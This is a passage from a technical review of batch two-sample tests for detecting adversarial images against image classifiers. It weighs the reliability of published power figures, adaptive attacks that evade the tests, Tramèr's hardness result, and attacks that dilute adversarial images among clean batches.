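The size of the reference set limits how much a larger batch can help. With n = 100 reference images, the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), is about 33 for a batch of m = 50 query images and about 91 for m = 1,000. Making the batch twenty times larger therefore increases the effective size less than threefold, and the effective size stays below 100 however large the batch is.

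USAD's results at a share of 10% follow this pattern. Increasing the batch from 50 to 100 images raised the effective size from 33 to 50, and power rose by 0.19. Increasing it from 500 to 1,000 raised the effective size only from 83 to 91, and power rose by 0.03.

The rule also explains the poor results at 5%. USAD had a power of 0.650 at a share of 10% with an effective size of 33. To match that at 5%, it would need an effective size of about 133, which is impossible with 100 reference images. It would need a batch of 400 with 200 reference images, but only about 154 with 1,000. Reference images are usually easier to collect than suspicious traffic, so enlarging the reference set is the obvious first step.

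If only 1% of the images were adversarial, the same power would require 100 times the effective size, or about 6,700 images in each sample. A firm vetting a large dataset could use samples that large, but the test would then be limited by how well the reference set matches ordinary clean data rather than by its size.

### How far to trust the figures

Some results differ considerably between tables in the 2026 paper. All the figures below are for PGD on ResNet-18, with 50 adversarial images per batch.

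| Test and budget | Power in the main results | Power elsewhere in the paper | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, 2/255 | 0.200 | 0.280 | bandwidth experiment |
| SAMMD, 4/255 | 0.832 | 0.562 | transfer experiment, with ResNet-18 as the attacked network |
| VD, 2/255 | 0.687 | 0.777 | comparison of ways to combine VD and PCD |
| PCD, 3/255 | 0.924 | 0.313 | comparison of ways to combine VD and PCD |
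| USAD, 2/255 | 0.925 | 0.779 | comparison of ways to combine VD and PCD |

With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error of a measured power is at most 0.016, so random draws of batches can't explain these gaps. Differences in the reference set could explain some of them. The bandwidth experiment and the comparison of combinations used 100 reference images, but the paper doesn't give the number for the main results. If the main results used fewer, the larger set would explain why VD and SAMMD did better at 2/255, but not why PCD and USAD did worse.

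The settings for PCD are also unclear. Zhou and colleagues describe two kernels on covariance matrices but do not say which one each experiment used. They give fixed bandwidths in one paragraph and the median heuristic in another. The choice of kernel or bandwidth could change PCD's power, but it is hard to tell whether either could reduce that power from 0.924 to 0.313.

The lower figure for SAMMD at 4/255 appears to be more typical. In the main results, its power was 0.381 at 3/255 and 0.829 at 5/255, so we would expect about 0.6 at 4/255. The experiments on batch size and adversarial share reproduce the higher figure, so they may overstate SAMMD's power. Correcting this would widen USAD's lead, so the ranking of the two tests would not change.

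The quoted error margins for ImageNet-1K don't include the uncertainty from the choice of the 500 pictures the group attacked. The group drew every batch from the attacked pictures that fooled the classifier, so this choice affects all the batches together, and repeating the test doesn't average out its effect. For a statistic like VD with 50 images in each sample, a rough normal calculation suggests that the choice would typically shift a power near 50% by about nine percentage points. The quoted margins for ResNet-50 are mostly between one and three points. On CIFAR-10, where the group attacked 10,000 pictures, the same calculation gives a shift of about two points, or more if the attack succeeded on only some of them.

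The experiment at low adversarial shares appears to include fewer than the 500 tests the paper states. Rates based on 500 tests should be multiples of 0.002, but many of those for SAMMD and MMD-DUAL are not. All 40 are multiples of 1/90 after rounding, which suggests 90 tests. A power of 0.578 from 90 tests has a standard error of about 0.05. That is small compared with USAD's lead of 0.38 over MMD-DUAL in the same setting, but differences of a few points between the weaker methods can't be distinguished from noise.

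The main results are also limited because every iterative attack ran for only five steps, each one-fifth of the budget. Gao and colleagues used 20 steps, each one-tenth of the budget. Longer attacks would fool the classifier on more images and push many of them further past the decision boundary, but the effect on detection isn't obvious. The larger displacement should help SAMMD, while PCD might lose power if the features become more stable deeper inside the wrong category. The figures are therefore estimates for short attacks and may not apply to an attacker who uses more computation on each image.

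Large gaps between tests are more trustworthy than exact power values. USAD has higher power than SAMMD on both ResNets in the main table at every budget up to 4/255, often by 0.3 or more, and the ranking is the same on the wide ResNets. A difference of 0.05 between two tests could easily disappear in another run. Anyone relying on a particular power would need to measure it with their own classifier, reference set and batch size.

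The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Feng Liu co-wrote both main studies and the paper on Zhang and colleagues' defence, which uses SAMMD's kernel but reports classification accuracy instead of detection power. This overlap makes it less likely that SAMMD was run incorrectly in the 2026 experiments, but USAD's designers still chose the attacks, budgets and settings for the comparison. Both groups have released their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

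## Detection power when the attacker knows the test

The power figures so far come from attacks that tried only to fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner found that many detectors fail even against these attacks, but a defence also has to cope with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the detector and looks for images that fool the classifier while making the batch look clean. The code for SAMMD and USAD is public, so secrecy offers little protection. An adaptive attacker can lower a test's power but can't raise its false-alarm rate, which concerns only clean batches.

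### The attacker's trade-off

An adaptive attack has to cause misclassification and evade the test within one perturbation budget. Pushing an image into the wrong category moves its features, and the test is designed to detect that shift.

Zhang and colleagues argue from their theorem that evading detection conflicts with causing errors. The theorem bounds the classifier's error rate under attack by its clean error rate plus the L¹ divergence between the clean and adversarial distributions, so an attacker who shrinks the divergence to avoid detection also lowers the maximum error rate. Half the divergence is enough for the bound, because it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and "the classifier is wrong" is such an event. If a classifier errs on 5% of clean images and the attacker wants it to err on 60%, the largest gap must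 be at least 0.55.

The theorem, however, is about distributions of images, and penultimate-layer features contain less information than the images themselves. Whether a label is wrong depends on what the image shows, which can't always be determined from the features. For example, if an attacker perfectly exchanged the features of cat and dog images, the classifier would make errors but the distribution of features would not change. For a feature-based test, only experiments can show how severe the trade-off is. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, found that attacks can evade batch tests on network features by making adversarial images follow the clean distribution at all layers simultaneously.

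A larger perturbation budget eases the conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the test. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the best adaptive attack at 8/255 is at least as good as the best one at 4/255. In the earlier results, power generally rose with the budget because ordinary attacks used the larger budget only to fool the classifier, whereas an adaptive attacker can also use it to evade the test.

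### SAMMD and the retuning argument

Gao and colleagues made two kinds of evasive image for a ResNet-18. They made the first by only lowering the criterion that SAMMD uses to tune its kernel, and 89% of these images still fooled the classifier. They made the second by lowering the criterion and trying to raise the classifier's error at the same time, and 61% fooled it. The ordinary attack fooled it every time. SAMMD still detected both kinds, although the paper shows its power only in a graph. Gao and colleagues conclude that attacking the test also weakens the attack on the classifier.

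Surprisingly, the attack that didn't try to fool the classifier fooled it more often than the one that did, and the paper doesn't explain why. An attacker can probably tolerate the lower success rate. Someone with a copy of the classifier can check each image before sending it, and at a 61% success rate would need about 1.6 attempts on average for each image that works.

SAMMD tunes its kernel on part of the incoming data, after the attacker has committed to a set of images. Gao and colleagues also argue that this gives SAMMD an advantage, because the attacker can only target a version of the test with fixed parameters.

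Retuning the kernel after the attack helps the defender, but the benefit is limited because only the kernel's three parameters change. The features stay the same, and an attacker with the classifier can compute them. If the attack makes the distribution of features match the clean one, no bandwidth will separate the two on features alone, and the kernel's pixel factor can use only the tiny pixel changes. Even when the match is imperfect, retuning may add little. SAMMD's power barely changed across the bandwidths that Zhou and colleagues tried, so an attack that evades detection at one bandwidth may well evade it at the others.

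The tuning procedure is also public, so an attacker can run it in advance. Gao and colleagues showed that a retuned test can detect images made to evade a fixed kernel, but they did not try images made to evade the retuned test.

A monitor that tests small batches will usually need a kernel tuned in advance. That kernel is fixed when the attack arrives, so the argument no longer applies. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cut the power of an MMD test with a pre-trained kernel from 1.00 to 0.19 on samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images. A kernel trained to resist such attacks kept a power of 0.91. The images did not also have to fool a classifier.

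### VD, PCD and USAD under attack

Zhou and colleagues attacked each of their own tests with CIFAR-10 images designed to fool a ResNet-18 while keeping that test's statistic low. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and every image in the batch was adversarial.

| Test under attack | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 40 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
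| PCD | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Against ordinary PGD with ten images, VD and USAD had both scored 1.000 and PCD 0.486. VD was the best single statistic in most of the earlier experiments, but it lost the most power when the attacker knew the test. An operator who chose VD alone for its speed and its power on mixed batches would be very vulnerable to such an attacker. PCD lost only about 0.10 at ten images, which is the strongest reason so far for including it in USAD.

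All three tests regain power as the batch grows, because the attacks shrank the difference from clean images without removing it. VD still misses almost two in five batches of 50 images, while USAD misses none with 30 or more.

Zhou and colleagues argue that PCD is resilient because it is hard to make an image's features stable under noise while still fooling the classifier. PCD may also be harder to attack well because the random copies behind its covariance matrices make the attacker's objective noisy and slow to compute. If the attack was weak for that reason, a better one would lower the reported detection power.

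The results also suggest that the attack on USAD was not the strongest available. USAD's power of 0.818 with ten images is far above PCD's 0.486 against the ordinary attack, so VD was probably still contributing a good deal. Yet the attack on VD alone had reduced VD's power to 0.186. Images made to evade only VD might therefore have been harder for USAD to detect than the images aimed at USAD. The table doesn't show whether they would have been, because each row uses images aimed at that row's test.

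The paper's main text gives no fooling rate for these images, so a reader can't tell how much success against the classifier the attacker had to give up.

### Why 45% of batches and 0% of images are not comparable

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues adapted the CW attack, this time without a fixed perturbation budget. They ran it against PCD, USAD, and PFD, a 2025 detector that judges images one at a time. USAD flagged 44.8% of batches of 50 images and PCD flagged 41.5%. PFD flagged none of the images.

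The group takes this as evidence that USAD is much more robust than PFD, but USAD's rate is a share of batches and PFD's is a share of images. A batch rate that looks respectable can correspond to a very poor image rate. For example, a single-image detector that caught only 1.2% of evasive images, independently of one another, would still flag at least one image in 45% of batches of 50 such images.

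USAD's false-alarm rate is also measured per batch rather than per image. It wrongly flags about 5% of clean batches, while a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images would flag at least one image in 92% of clean batches.

A fair comparison would use PFD's scores to build a batch test that also flags 5% of clean batches. That test might have a detection rate above zero. If PFD normally flagged 5% of clean images, a clean batch of 50 would contain no flagged images only 8% of the time, so two batches in a row without any would be suspicious.

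The experiment also tested each detector on images designed to evade that detector, so it doesn't show whether images built to evade PFD would trigger USAD, or the reverse. This matters to an operator who uses the two kinds of detector together, since an attacker could try to evade both.

USAD's 44.8% is far below the 100% in the table above for the same batch size. One likely reason is that the changes were small, with an average L2 length of 0.072, a third of the length produced by changing every pixel value by 1/255. USAD missed almost half of the ordinary CW batches at 1/255, so many of these misses may be due to the small changes rather than the attempt to evade detection. The group reports no ordinary attack with changes of the same length, and again gives no fooling rate. The claim that 30 images are enough for USAD therefore rests on one adaptive attack at one budget.

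### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for single images, detecting an attack is closely tied to classifying the attacked image correctly.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. By the theorem, anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's.

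The construction runs the detector on a possibly altered image and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the image, the construction searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. When the altered image lies within ε/2 of x, the search succeeds because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct.

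The result is useful for checking claims about detectors, but it doesn't give a practical classifier, because searching all those images is computationally infeasible for a neural network. Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited by data more than by computing power, so it would be surprising if even an infeasible classifier were far better than the best known ones. The claims made for 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a classifier. One detector was said to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The main reason for these claims was that most of the detectors' designers had tested only fixed attacks. Some had tried adaptive attacks that were probably too weak.

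Zhou and colleagues cite this result as a reason to judge batches instead of single images. Batching changes the problem, but a version of the argument still applies. The proof works for any measure of distance, so a whole batch can be treated as a single input, with its distance from the original batch defined as that of its most altered image. Suppose a test accepted clean batches and rejected every batch in which an attack within ε made the classifier mislabel more than a fraction η of the images. The same search, run over whole batches, would then label at least a fraction 1 − η of the images correctly under any attack within ε/2.

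How surprising that would be depends on η. Tramèr reports that the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data reach about 79% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255. A batch test that caught every attack at 8/255 with more than 21% of images mislabelled would imply a classifier about as accurate as those. That would be remarkable for a network with no special training, but it is possible in principle. A test that caught every attack with more than 1% mislabelled would imply 99% accuracy at 4/255, far beyond anything known at the time. Batch tests can avoid the hardness result only by letting some adversarial images through.

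The theorem doesn't contradict the results of Gao and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues, because neither group claims to detect every possible attack. But it is a reason to be cautious about a power of 1.00 against one adaptive attack, especially when the same people designed both the test and the attack.

### Spreading the images thinly

An attacker can also evade a batch test by mixing a few adversarial images into many clean ones. The attacker has to guess the batch size but doesn't need to know the features or the kernel. USAD flagged batches of 50 containing one adversarial image no more often than clean batches, even at a perturbation size of 8/255. At that rate, sending 100 adversarial images would take 100 batches, or 5,000 queries, most of which could come from other users.

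Spreading adversarial images thinly among clean ones also makes it more effective for an attacker to reduce the difference the statistic measures. Under the sample-size rule, if the attacker halves both the adversarial share and that difference, the defender needs about 16 times the effective sample size for the same power.

The operator can make it harder to spread an attack thinly across batches by forming each batch from a single account or source, so that other people's clean images don't dilute it. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts or adding their own clean images. A dishonest annotator, for example, could alter only 2% of the pictures in a contribution of 10,000 and still submit 200 adversarial images.

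Slowing an attacker down helps when the harm depends on volume, as when someone floods a content filter, but it helps little when a single misclassified image is enough to cause the harm.
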